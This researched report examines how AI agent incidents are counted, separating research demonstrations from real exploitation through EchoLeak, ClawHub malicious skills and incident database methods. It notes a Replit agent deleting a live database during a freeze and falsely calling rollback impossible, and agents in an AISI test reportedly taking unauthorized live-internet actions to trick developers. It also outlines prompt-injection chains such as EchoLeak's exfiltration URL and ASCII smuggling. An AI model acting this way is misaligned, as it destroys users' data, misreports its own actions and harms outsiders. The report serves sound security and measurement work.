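# Counting AI agent incidents: researcher demonstrations and real-world exploitation

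## What separates a demonstrated attack from an incident

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a command line. Office assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a user's emails and files before answering a question, also fall into this category. Since 2022, security researchers have shown many methods of turning these programs against their users. Attackers have tried some of these methods on real targets, and agents have also destroyed data when nobody was attacking them.

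People use the word "incident" for research demonstrations, real attacks and failures with no attacker, so a bare count of incidents is hard to interpret. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, sorted 487 records of publicly disclosed events by how each one came to light. Disclosures to vendors and research demonstrations made up 285 records, attacks or attempts in the wild 110, and failures with no attacker 92. A demonstration and a theft both matter to anyone securing an agent, but only the theft has a victim, and establishing each requires different evidence.

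### Prompt injection, disclosure and CVEs

Many attacks on agents rely on prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads as data, such as an email or a web page. The injection is "indirect" when the text comes from a third party rather than the user. It works because the language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the fetched material as one text. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in Copilot, explains that vendors struggle to filter out hostile instructions because requests in ordinary language, unlike database queries, have no strict format that a program can check.

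A researcher who finds such a weakness usually writes a proof of concept, which is a working example of the attack, and sends it privately to the vendor. The vendor fixes the product, and the researcher then publishes the finding. Security professionals call this coordinated or responsible disclosure. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), treats such exchanges as routine but warns that a public proof of concept can make it more likely that an attacker will use the flaw.

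Publication often comes with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier for one software flaw. The numbering authority that assigns it may be the company that makes the product, as Microsoft is for Copilot. The number shows that the flaw exists, but not that anyone used it or that customers have anything to install. For example, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers a flaw that required no action from customers.

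### The steps of evidence

Several steps lie between a suspicion and a documented harm.

| Step | What establishes it | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Someone suspects a flaw | Reasoning from the design, or a likeness to a known flaw; nobody has run an attack | Suspected flaw |
| An attack works in a laboratory | A repeatable test against a simulated mailbox, website or tool | Demonstrated attack |
| An attack works on a live product | A proof of concept that runs against the product as customers use it, ideally with the vendor's confirmation | Demonstrated attack |
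| A real attacker tries | Hostile content or activity that someone finds outside a test | Observed attempt |
| The attacker succeeds | Logs, or an admission by the victim or vendor, showing that the attack worked against a party that had not agreed to it | Confirmed exploitation |
| Harm follows | A record of the consequence for a real party, such as stolen files or lost money | Realized harm |

InjecAgent, a laboratory test suite that Kumar and colleagues examined, has 1,054 cases that combine 17 tools a user might call with 62 attacks. Each case puts a hostile instruction in a tool's reply. When an agent fails a case, the tester learns that hostile text can steer it, but not whether the same text would get past the filters around a commercial product.

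CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities for which it has reliable evidence of "active exploitation", a term that excludes scanning, security research and proofs of concept. The attacker must intend to succeed and must act without the permission of the system's owner. Failed attempts also count, including attacks on machines that turn out not to be vulnerable and on honeypots, which are decoys that defenders set up to attract intruders. Active exploitation of a flaw therefore does not establish that anyone lost anything. Applying the definition to agents takes some interpretation, because CISA wrote it around malicious code and an email used for prompt injection may contain only ordinary sentences.

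To rank vulnerabilities, CISA (2022) uses a coarser scale with three values: "none", "public PoC" (a public proof of concept) and "active". "None" means that there is neither evidence of active exploitation nor a public proof of concept, so an attack that works on a live product can remain at "none" while its discoverers keep it private. "Active" requires shared, observable and reliable evidence of exploitation, and CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, specifies use "by real attackers". CISA advises analysts to date their answer because it reflects only what they know at the time. The answer can change if a victim later finds evidence of an attack in old logs.

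### EchoLeak: an attack that worked, with no known victim

The best-known demonstrated attack on an agent is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot found by Aim Labs, the research team of the start-up Aim Security. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) interviewed the company's co-founder, Adir Gruss. He said the team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot to test a suspicion that it had weaknesses like those that let attackers take over laptops and phones in earlier decades.

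In January 2025, Aim Labs had a working attack on Copilot. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like normal business text but carries instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, it retrieves the email along with internal material, and the instructions lead it to put sensitive data into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically contacts that address, which sends the data to the outsider. The attack had to get past a filter for injected instructions and controls meant to stop data from leaving. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim Labs' own account, describes how the team improved the attack so that it no longer needed the user to click a link.

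"Zero-click" can mislead here, because the victim never has to open the hostile email or click on anything in it but does have to use Copilot. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* points out that in Aim's demonstration video, the victim sends Copilot a message on a subject that the email mentions. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog note on Aim's article, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products. He expects the problem wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out.

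The disclosure took about five months, which Gruss considered very long:

- **January 2025:** Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to the Microsoft Security Response Center.
- **April 2025:** Microsoft tried a first fix. It also reserved the CVE number on 9 April, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public copy of the vulnerability record.
- **May 2025:** Microsoft found further security issues around the flaw, and deployed a fix on its own servers, so that customers had nothing to install.
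- **11 June 2025:** Microsoft published its advisory and Aim Labs its research.

There are two public versions of Microsoft's position on whether customers were affected. The weaker is that the company had no evidence of exploitation. The stronger, which Microsoft gave Goldman, is that no customer was affected. BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) infers from the lack of evidence that the flaw "impacted no customers". That inference holds only if Microsoft's logs would have shown an attack, and BleepingComputer does not describe what Microsoft checked. Aim Labs said more cautiously that it was not aware of any affected customer. Ravia also relies on Microsoft for the claim that no customer was affected.

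Ravia also told readers that their organizations were "very likely" at risk until the fix, because no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. This does not contradict Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so many organizations may have had a vulnerable product without any of them being breached. Such exposure is a hazard, meaning a flaw or event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not.

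On the steps above, EchoLeak ranks as an attack that works on a live product. Nobody has published evidence that a real attacker has tried it, and Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 does not move it to a higher step. Aim warned that other agents might have the same weakness. For products on which nobody has tried the attack, that warning ranks lower, as a suspicion.

Published studies have not always kept this distinction clear. Reddy and Gujral subtitle their study "The First Real-World Zero-Click Prompt Injection Exploit in a Production LLM System" and describe a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration". But they also report no evidence of exploitation in the wild and conclude that coordinated disclosure "prevented harm". "Real-world" is accurate if it refers to the product, which was widely used, but a reader who sees only the title will probably assume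 there was a real victim. Kumar and colleagues coded the event as demonstrated because no source documented harm to a customer.

### How an event came to light, and whether anyone was harmed

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, with no attacker involved. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out the tool. Fortune (2025) reported from his posts that the agent had wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback described in the agent's replies as impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion.

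The steps of evidence describe the progress of an attack, so they do not fit a case like this one, in which the Replit agent caused harm without an attack. Kumar and colleagues therefore record two things separately for every event. The first is how the event came to light: through responsible disclosure, a research demonstration, an attack or attempt in the wild, or a failure with no attacker. The second is whether a real party suffered a real consequence. Researchers' work is mostly harmless and events from the field mostly are not, but every combination occurs.

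EchoLeak is a typical research finding in that it had no victim, but research can also reach people who never agreed to take part. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published an add-on, or "skill", on ClawdHub, a marketplace for users of the AI assistant Moltbot. 404 Media reported that he ran a script that raised its download count by 4,000 to make it look trustworthy, and that anyone who used the skill saw a message saying they had been hacked, harmlessly. Developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment, according to The Stack. O'Reilly stole nothing, but his code ran on strangers' computers. Kumar and colleagues use a threshold for harm low enough to include this kind of event. They count a 2026 demonstration as realized because attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented.

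A disclosure can also have a victim in a more familiar sense. Kumar and colleagues class another 2026 record as a responsible disclosure, although someone had used an exposed release token, a credential for publishing software, to publish an unauthorized version of a package. Only five of the 285 records from disclosures and research demonstrations had a documented consequence for a real party.

Real-world events also differ in whether they caused confirmed harm. Replit's deletion did real damage. A bug at the project-management company Asana let users of its connector for AI agents see other customers' projects and tasks. *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list by the software vendor Oso, describes the impact as a risk of exposure with no confirmed exploit. The bug involved no known attacker and, as far as anyone has confirmed, created only a hazard.

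With a real attacker, the outcome is often the hardest part to establish. Shortly after O'Reilly's experiment, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the same marketplace, by then called ClawHub, and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 appeared to come from a single campaign. The audit is evidence of a large-scale attempt, but it doesn't establish whether any computers were compromised, or how many. Snyk, another security company, warned people who had followed one publisher's installation instructions in the previous 48 hours to assume that their machines were compromised. That is sensible advice for people who may have been affected, but it is weaker evidence than a finding that their machines were compromised.

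The clearest example of a failed attempt is an attack on CISA's honeypot. A real attacker is trying to succeed, and the malicious code may run, but the machine is a decoy and the attacker obtains no real information. An analyst can be confident that the attack failed because the defenders built the target and watched it. Analysts can seldom be as certain about attempts against ordinary users. Kumar and colleagues found a documented consequence in 92 of their 110 real-world records. The other 18 may include both failed attacks and attacks whose results nobody recorded.

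## How incident databases classify demonstrated attacks

General databases of AI incidents cover everything from car crashes to deepfakes. They mostly classify each event as either an incident or a risk that has not yet led to harm. A demonstrated attack such as EchoLeak is hard to classify because it works but has no known victim. Human editors make the decision at the AI Incident Database (AIID), while language models make it at the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The two databases have similar definitions but can classify the same kind of attack very differently.

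### The AIID's definitions of incident and issue

The AIID is a public archive of news articles, court filings and other documents about harm involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules its editors now follow. It defines an incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An issue is an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The harm is "alleged" because editors record what public sources claim and do not investigate whether each claim is true.

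The database also separates reports from incidents. A report is one source document, such as a news article. An incident is a numbered entry in which editors summarize one event. Editors add later articles about the event, and any lawsuit or recall that follows from it, to the same entry, so ten articles about one theft count as one incident.

A coordinated campaign may also count as a single incident if the same people ran it with the same tools and aims. Editors can add separate entries for individual victims when those cases are well documented and useful to look up, but not just to increase the number of records. Under this rule, the 335 malicious skills that Koi attributed to one campaign on ClawHub would probably not become 335 incidents.

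McGregor, Paeth and Lam introduced issues as a category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), two years after the AIID opened to the public, because reports that did not meet the criteria for an incident had piled up in the review queue. One of their examples is research in which slight changes to street signs fooled machine-learning software. They explained that this was not an incident because nobody had yet exploited the vulnerability, but that people could still learn from it and prevent harm. They compared the distinction to the one in computer security between a vulnerability and an actual exposure. The new category let the AIID publish such research without adding it to the incident count, which had grown from under 100 in November 2020 to slightly over 400.

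### The five-question test

Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions for deciding whether something is an incident:

1. Is there a specific event, as opposed to a general risk, trend or criticism?
2. Does the source establish that an AI system was involved, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the AI system help to produce the harmful event?
4. Is there harm or credible near harm to an identifiable party, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
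5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The editors' third question is whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system does not have to be the main cause.

The Replit agent's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database passes all five. Lemkin recovered the data, but the guide does not require severe or lasting damage. EchoLeak passes most of the questions. Aim Labs attacked a named product, Copilot's behavior was essential to the attack, and Microsoft confirmed the flaw. EchoLeak fails on harm because no source identifies anyone who lost data.

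Atherton and McGregor list types of material that editors should presume are not incidents, including "Proof-of-concept security demonstrations without exploitation-related harm or credible external near harm". The list also includes benchmark failures that stay inside testing, so an agent's failure in a laboratory suite such as InjecAgent does not count as an incident.

Editors therefore normally classify a vulnerability report as an issue. It becomes an incident if attackers use the weakness, if a real target comes close to harm, or if an AI system with unsafe permissions causes actual unauthorized access, disclosure or control, even without an attacker. The Asana bug, for example, could qualify as an incident if one customer had seen another's projects. Editors may depart from these presumptions when a source documents a concrete event that meets the tests for causation and harm.

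### Whether a researcher's discovery can count as near harm

Editors could admit most demonstrated attacks if they read the exception for near harm generously. In a near-harm event, an AI system helps create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but something independent of the system prevents the harm. One of the guide's examples is a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

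Aim Labs was independent of Copilot and was not one of its safeguards. Microsoft also credited the team with preventing harm, thanking it in a statement to Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) for responsibly reporting the flaw so that the company could address it before it affected customers. On a generous reading, EchoLeak was a near miss in which Aim Labs intervened before harm occurred.

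The rest of the guide does not support that reading. In two of its examples, someone interrupts an event already under way. The worker stops a moving robot, and a bank employee steps in when the victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money. With EchoLeak, there is no evidence that anyone had sent a hostile email to a victim, so Aim Labs had no attack to interrupt. Atherton and McGregor count an attempted exploit as near harm only if a real target had already entered a documented chain of events, and they warn editors not to treat every proof of concept this way. The generous reading would also leave very few cases for the exclusion to cover, because one could argue that a researcher prevents harm whenever they report a flaw before an attacker uses it.

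A researcher could still be the outside factor once an attack has begun. If someone installed one of the malicious skills on ClawHub, and a researcher got the attacker's server shut down before it collected any passwords, the attack would have a real target and an outside intervention. Editors could then record near harm if a source documented the sequence.

Tests can also involve outsiders. The AI Incident Database's *GitHub repositories* page summarizes an event that began on 26 July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, many of which were allegedly attempts to trick real developers into accepting malicious code. AISI detected and contained the activity, and nobody identified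 any resulting harm. "Near harm" is a much more plausible description here than for a typical proof of concept, because these developers had not agreed to take part.

The near-harm rule also affects which real attacks the AIID counts. If an attacker emails hostile instructions to a Copilot user and Microsoft's filter removes them, the event usually isn't near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked. If the email gets past the filter but the data theft fails because the attacker misconfigured the receiving server, the event may qualify, since a "failed step" can be what prevented the harm. The attacker's intent and the threat to the user are the same in both cases. Because the AIID leaves out many blocked attempts, a low incident count is poor evidence that few attackers are trying.

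### What the AIID's editors have done in practice

The AIID holds at least two press reports on EchoLeak, one from BleepingComputer (number 5307) and one from Dark Reading (number 5329). Neither page shows an incident number, which suggests that editors filed both reports as issues. That would be consistent with the guide, but neither page is labeled as an issue, and editors may also hold a report for review when they are unsure where it belongs.

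Other findings by researchers do have incident numbers. The AI Incident Database lists one as Incident 1218, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*. The flaw reportedly let people use Copilot to read and summarize files without creating an entry in the audit log, an organization's record of who opened what. The security researcher Zack Korman disclosed it to Microsoft. The database entry relies on a single article on the website of the company Pistachio and identifies no attacker.

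The editors do not explain why they treated the flaw as an incident, but they list Copilot's business customers and organizations that rely on audit logs for compliance and security as allegedly harmed. Their reason may be that the flaw could leave these organizations with incomplete logs even without an attack. If an employee asked Copilot to summarize a file during ordinary work and no log entry appeared, the organization's records were already wrong. EchoLeak, by contrast, has no effect on a customer until someone sends a hostile email. Whether a gap in a log is serious enough to count as harm is debatable, particularly as the database entry does not name an organization that suffered because of one.

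*Microsoft Copilot Reportedly Able to Access Cached Data from Since-Private GitHub Repositories* (2025), Incident 1174 in the AI Incident Database, summarizes a finding by the company Lasso Security about GitHub, a site where developers store code. Copilot could return material from GitHub projects that had briefly been public, even after their owners had deleted them or made them private. Lasso traced this to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which had kept copies of more than 20,000 projects. The copies allegedly included access keys and internal software packages. This incident fits the same explanation, because the exposure already existed in the product and did not depend on a hostile message.

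Incident 838 is harder to reconcile with the current rules. According to the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Copilot* page, European researchers asked Copilot medical questions and found that it gave accurate information only 54% of the time. They judged that 42% of its responses could cause moderate to severe harm. The summary mentions no patient who acted on the advice, so the event looks like the kind of test failure that Atherton and McGregor now presume is not an incident.

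All three entries predate version 2 of the guide, which is dated 1 October 2026. By default, editors apply version 2 to new entries and to those they are revising. Atherton and McGregor want any broad clean-up of older entries to be a planned project. The database's total still includes entries that editors might classify differently today.

The tags also make agent incidents harder to count. Atherton and McGregor reserve the "AI agent systems" tag for cases with evidence that a system carried out consequential, multi-step actions through tools or delegated permissions. A system does not qualify just because it has access to tools or its vendor calls it an "agent". Incident 1218 lists only Microsoft 365 Copilot as a system, so a search for the agent tag would miss it.

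### How the OECD monitor classifies events

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A demonstrated attack with no victim is a hazard under the OECD's definitions because it "could plausibly lead" to such harm.

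The monitor has applied the definitions automatically since November 2024, and the OECD has been relabeling older records in the same way. As the method stood in September 2025, it had five steps:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events that have AI-related tags.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
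3. The models repeat this classification for each article, using the article's content. The most common label among the articles becomes the event's label.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm. It works from three articles, which the software selects by the ranking of the outlets that published them.
5. The software compares the new summary with those already in the monitor and picks the ten most similar. o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

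Each day, the OECD's monitor processes events that are one to four days old and adds new articles to their records. The OECD warns that articles appearing later are likely to become a separate event. If a researcher publishes a flaw in June and presents it at a conference in August, the monitor could record it twice. Under the AIID's rules, editors would attach both sets of articles to one entry.

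Under the majority rule, a few articles can decide how a record is classified. The OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024) covers a talk by Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, who demonstrated ways to misuse Copilot. The monitor classified seven of the record's 13 articles as describing an incident, four as describing a hazard, and two as complementary information. The last two were Slovak articles about whether the label "AI" deters shoppers.

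The generated explanation for Wired's article on Bargury's research states that "No actual harm is reported" and classifies the event as a hazard. The explanation for The Register's article refers to "actual exploits and demonstrations" and classifies the event as an incident. If two of the seven incident judgments had been hazard judgments instead, hazards would have outnumbered incidents six to five.

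Republished stories can also influence the result. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Exposes Private GitHub Data*, which covers Lasso's finding, contains 17 articles. The same TechCrunch story appears to be included three times, twice under slightly different headlines and once on a site called RocketNews, and each copy was labeled separately. Three of the 17 articles are unrelated to the finding. One is Radboud University's guidance on generative AI, and the other two are about Amsterdam stopping a trial of Copilot. The monitor labeled both Amsterdam articles hazards, but this did not change the outcome because the 14 related articles were all labeled incidents.

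The explanation at the top of a record can hide such disagreements. In the Black Hat and GitHub data records, this explanation repeats the first listed article's explanation word for word. Visitors to the Black Hat record read that the demonstration involved "actual harms" and must check the individual articles to find the four hazard labels.

A single database record sometimes combines events that have little in common. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot and xAI Grok AI Incidents* (2026) covers both Reprompt, an attack that researchers developed to steal a Copilot user's data after a single click, and sexualized images of women and minors that xAI's Grok generated without their consent. The people in the images were real victims, but the record identifies nobody who lost data through Reprompt. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Criticized for Security Flaws and Developer Disruption* (2025) covers a vulnerability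 that could let an attacker run code, along with complaints about software bugs and the product's forced integration.

The published method has no category for complementary information, although the monitor's records use one. It also gives the number of incidents and hazards found each day as around 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another. The OECD may have changed its models or instructions since September 2025, so the five steps may not describe exactly how it labeled the 2026 records.

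### Nine disclosures in the OECD monitor

Nine of the monitor's records from 2024 to 2026 concern researchers' findings about Copilot, GitHub Copilot or Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. They include the records on the Black Hat talk, the GitHub data and Reprompt. Another, the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data*, covers work by Johann Rehberger and other researchers. They combined prompt injection with "ASCII smuggling", which hides data in characters the user cannot see. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* covers the audit-log flaw.

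The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* describes CamoLeak, in which hidden instructions made a coding assistant leak private code through image links. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) covers Capsule Security's findings on Agentforce and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The security company Varonis discovered the flaws described in two other OECD records, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) and *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Both attacks used specially crafted web links.

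| Record | What happened | Known victim of an attack | Label | Generated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, August 2024 | Bargury demonstrated attacks on Copilot at Black Hat | None | Incident | The demonstration involved "actual harms" |
| OECD, August 2024 | Researchers extracted data from Copilot with ASCII smuggling | None | Incident | The attack was "realized" and led to data theft |
| OECD, February 2025 | Lasso found that Copilot could return private GitHub data | None, but the exposure affected more than 16,000 organizations | Incident | The use of Copilot led to "harm or risk of harm" |
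| OECD, August 2025 | A researcher found that Copilot could read files without a log entry | None | Incident | There was no specific harm event, but the risk was "real and present" |
| OECD, October 2025 | Researchers leaked private code through GitHub Copilot Chat | None | Incident | The flaw led to "realized or imminent harm" |
| OECD, January 2026 | Researchers developed the Reprompt attack | None for Reprompt | Incident | Reprompt was "a realized security incident" |
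| OECD, April 2026 | Capsule found flaws in Copilot Studio and Agentforce | None | Incident | The flaws were "exploited in practice" |
| OECD, June 2026 | Varonis found SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | None | Incident | Microsoft patched the flaw "after being exploited" |
| OECD, August 2026 | Varonis found a flaw in two versions of Copilot | None | Incident | There was realized harm or "a direct pathway to harm" |

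The monitor labeled all nine as incidents, but the reasons conflict with each other and often with the OECD's definitions. In several, the model classified a successful demonstration as harm that had already happened. Computer security vocabulary may be partly responsible. An "exploit" can be any working attack, including one a researcher runs in a test, so an article about a successful exploit can read as if someone had used it against a victim.

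The April and June 2026 records contain the most serious claims, because they cite actual exploitation in their reasons. But neither record identifies an attacker or a victim, and both summaries describe only a security company's discovery and the vendors' patches. Neither record is enough on its own to confirm exploitation.

The model labeled the audit-log flaw an incident, although it also wrote that no harm had been reported. It did the same in the OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), about a flaw that the security company Radware found in an OpenAI research agent. Its stated reason was that the flaw was directly linked to possible harm, even though "no exploitation was confirmed". Under the OECD's definitions, possible harm makes an event a hazard. In the OECD's *GitLab Duo AI Vulnerability Exposes Source Code and Confidential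 Data* (2025), the model cited the researchers' own successful attacks on a coding assistant as evidence of harm.

The monitor does not always classify demonstrated attacks this way. The OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) describes a prompt injection flaw that the security company PromptArmor found in the AI assistant of Slack, a workplace chat service. Because Slack had patched the flaw before anyone documented damage, the generated reason describes it as "plausible future harm rather than a realized incident". The ASCII smuggling record, from the same month, also concerns a patched flaw with no known victim, but it describes the attack as "realized".

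The sample is small and came from searches for particular products, so it cannot provide an error rate for the monitor, and hazard labels may be more common for other demonstrations. It still shows that an incident label in the monitor does not reliably indicate a victim. Both the monitor and the AIID treat the audit-log flaw and the exposed GitHub data as incidents. Under the AIID's current guide, the other seven findings would count as issues unless someone documented exploitation or near harm.

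Researchers also use these labels and records to study trends. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's media reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. A larger share for cyberattacks could come from more attacks, more security research or greater press interest in that research. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a broader problem, which is that the monitor's rising monthly totals combine changes in media attention, the spread of AI systems and how often each use causes harm.

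### MITRE ATLAS, AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, labels each of its case studies as an exercise or an incident, so a researcher's demonstration can have a detailed entry without appearing to be a real attack. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository includes controversies as well as incidents, so an entry there does not necessarily involve actual harm.

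The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AIID and uses language models to classify them. It therefore depends on the AIID's decisions about what to admit, and may include entries that would not pass the current guide. For incident 1218, the machine-applied MIT labels on the AIID page place the event under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" and describe it as unintentional and post-deployment. None of the labels records whether an attacker used the flaw or a researcher only reported it, so a count of that category can combine vulnerabilities with attacks.

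The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a similar tool that rates severity in a separate step. For that step, the language model receives only structured information about the reported harms, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to misclassifications. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision so that people can investigate mistakes. Withholding the articles may reduce the influence of alarming headlines, but the rating still depends on whether the structured information describes actual or potential harm.

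MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) acknowledges that language models sometimes invent details and tend to rate incidents within a narrow part of the scale. If severity scores cluster, a disclosure with no victim and a damaging theft may receive similar scores. MIT has begun a pilot study comparing the models' ratings with the consensus of human experts to find out which classifications need improvement.

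## Two catalogues that separate demonstration from harm

In 2026, two groups published catalogues that cover only AI agents and separate real harm from demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues compiled one, the Agent Incident Registry, at the software company Anaconda. *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, by Wang, Alam and colleagues, describes the other, which they built at Texas A&M University for ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds reported incidents and runs current agents through them.

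Both groups found that most harm from agents comes from events in the field and very little comes from research. They disagree about who causes the harm in the field. Attackers account for more than half of the harmful field events in the part of the Registry most comparable to ROGUE-AI's catalogue, but only about one in seven in the catalogue itself.

### How events enter the Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, researchers' write-ups, threat intelligence, press reports and court records. According to the Registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), curators gather leads by type of source and never by type of attack, so that they apply one classification to everything. The search produced 602 candidates. After checking for shared identifiers, sources and quotations, and for similar titles,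 the curator merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records.

The Registry covers generative AI systems and autonomous machines, including self-driving vehicles. An event can qualify if the system took an action, was the target of an AI-specific exposure, or produced output that a person acted on. Security tests can qualify too. Every event must involve something particular to agents, such as tool use or authority delegated by a user. Kumar and colleagues exclude deepfakes, disputes over training data, and jailbreaks that only get a chatbot to produce forbidden text.

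Each record needs at least one source that the curators retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it that establishes the event. The curators prefer a vendor, researcher, court or regulator as the source, but they accept a secondary report when the original is unavailable and mark the record as medium confidence. There are 30 medium-confidence records and 457 high-confidence ones. Another 52 leads had no retrievable support, so the curators quarantine them and exclude them from all statistics. Meeting this rule shows that a source made a claim but not that the claim is true, so a researcher's exaggeration would pass if it was quoted accurately.

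One record can stand for a single event, a campaign, a coordinated advisory or a vulnerability, so a campaign that fills a marketplace with malicious add-ons counts the same as one user's deleted database. If researchers disclose a flaw and attackers later use it, the attack gets its own record only when it has a separate source and raises a separate question of harm. These rules keep heavy press coverage from inflating the total, but because records vary in size, the total does not measure the number of victims.

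One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, then checked all 487 records. Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic because the second person was not labeling independently. The check could catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often two people working separately would have labeled an event differently.

Kumar and colleagues' employer also has a commercial interest in the subject. Anaconda (2026) announced on 4 August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, which sells security products for AI. Kumar and colleagues disclose this as a conflict of interest that bears on both the collection and the coding of records. They planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the data on 5 September 2026. A security company benefits if attacks look common and damaging, and the small number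 of disclosed attacks with victims does not help it. The conflict therefore matters more for the count of attacks in the wild.

### Outcomes by how an event came to light

The table below shows how events came to light and whether they caused harm. The right-hand column covers only the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Its figures are sums of the counts Kumar and colleagues give for each level of autonomy.

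| How the event came to light | Realized harm, all records | Realized harm, generative agent acted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 92 of 110 (84%) | 44 of 56 (79%) |
| Failure with no attacker | 87 of 92 (95%) | 34 of 38 (89%) |
| Responsible disclosure | 2 of 199 (1%) | 2 of 164 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 3 of 86 (3%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Total | 184 of 487 (38%) | 81 of 336 (24%) |

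The outcome depends so much on the kind of event that the totals mainly reflect how many of each kind the curators found. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating either total as the risk of using an agent.

The high figures for field events may also reflect what gets reported. Safeguards that hold seldom appear in public reports, so failed attacks usually go unrecorded. The 84% is the share of recorded attacks and attempts that had a documented consequence, and the success rate of all attempts could be far lower. Similarly, people write about an agent's mistake mostly when it has caused them harm.

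The right-hand column is the better guide to assistants and coding agents. It excludes 43 of the 87 harmful failures with no attacker because they involved machines without generative AI. It also excludes 48 of the 92 harmful events in the wild, mostly because the AI system was the target of the attack or a person acted on its output. These events had real victims, but they are not examples of an agent doing something harmful.

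### When research has real consequences

Kumar and colleagues list the five disclosures and demonstrations that they count as harmful. They give an identifier and a reason for each without naming the event, but the reasons closely match other public accounts.

The 2024 case is probably an experiment by the security researcher Bar Lanyado, who studied how language models recommend software packages that do not exist. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* reports that his fake package received more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. Several large companies used or recommended it, and Alibaba included it in the installation instructions for one of its projects. These were downloads of a researcher's test package, although the article's headline refers to hackers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 731* appears to cover the same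 package but gives the number of downloads as more than 15,000.

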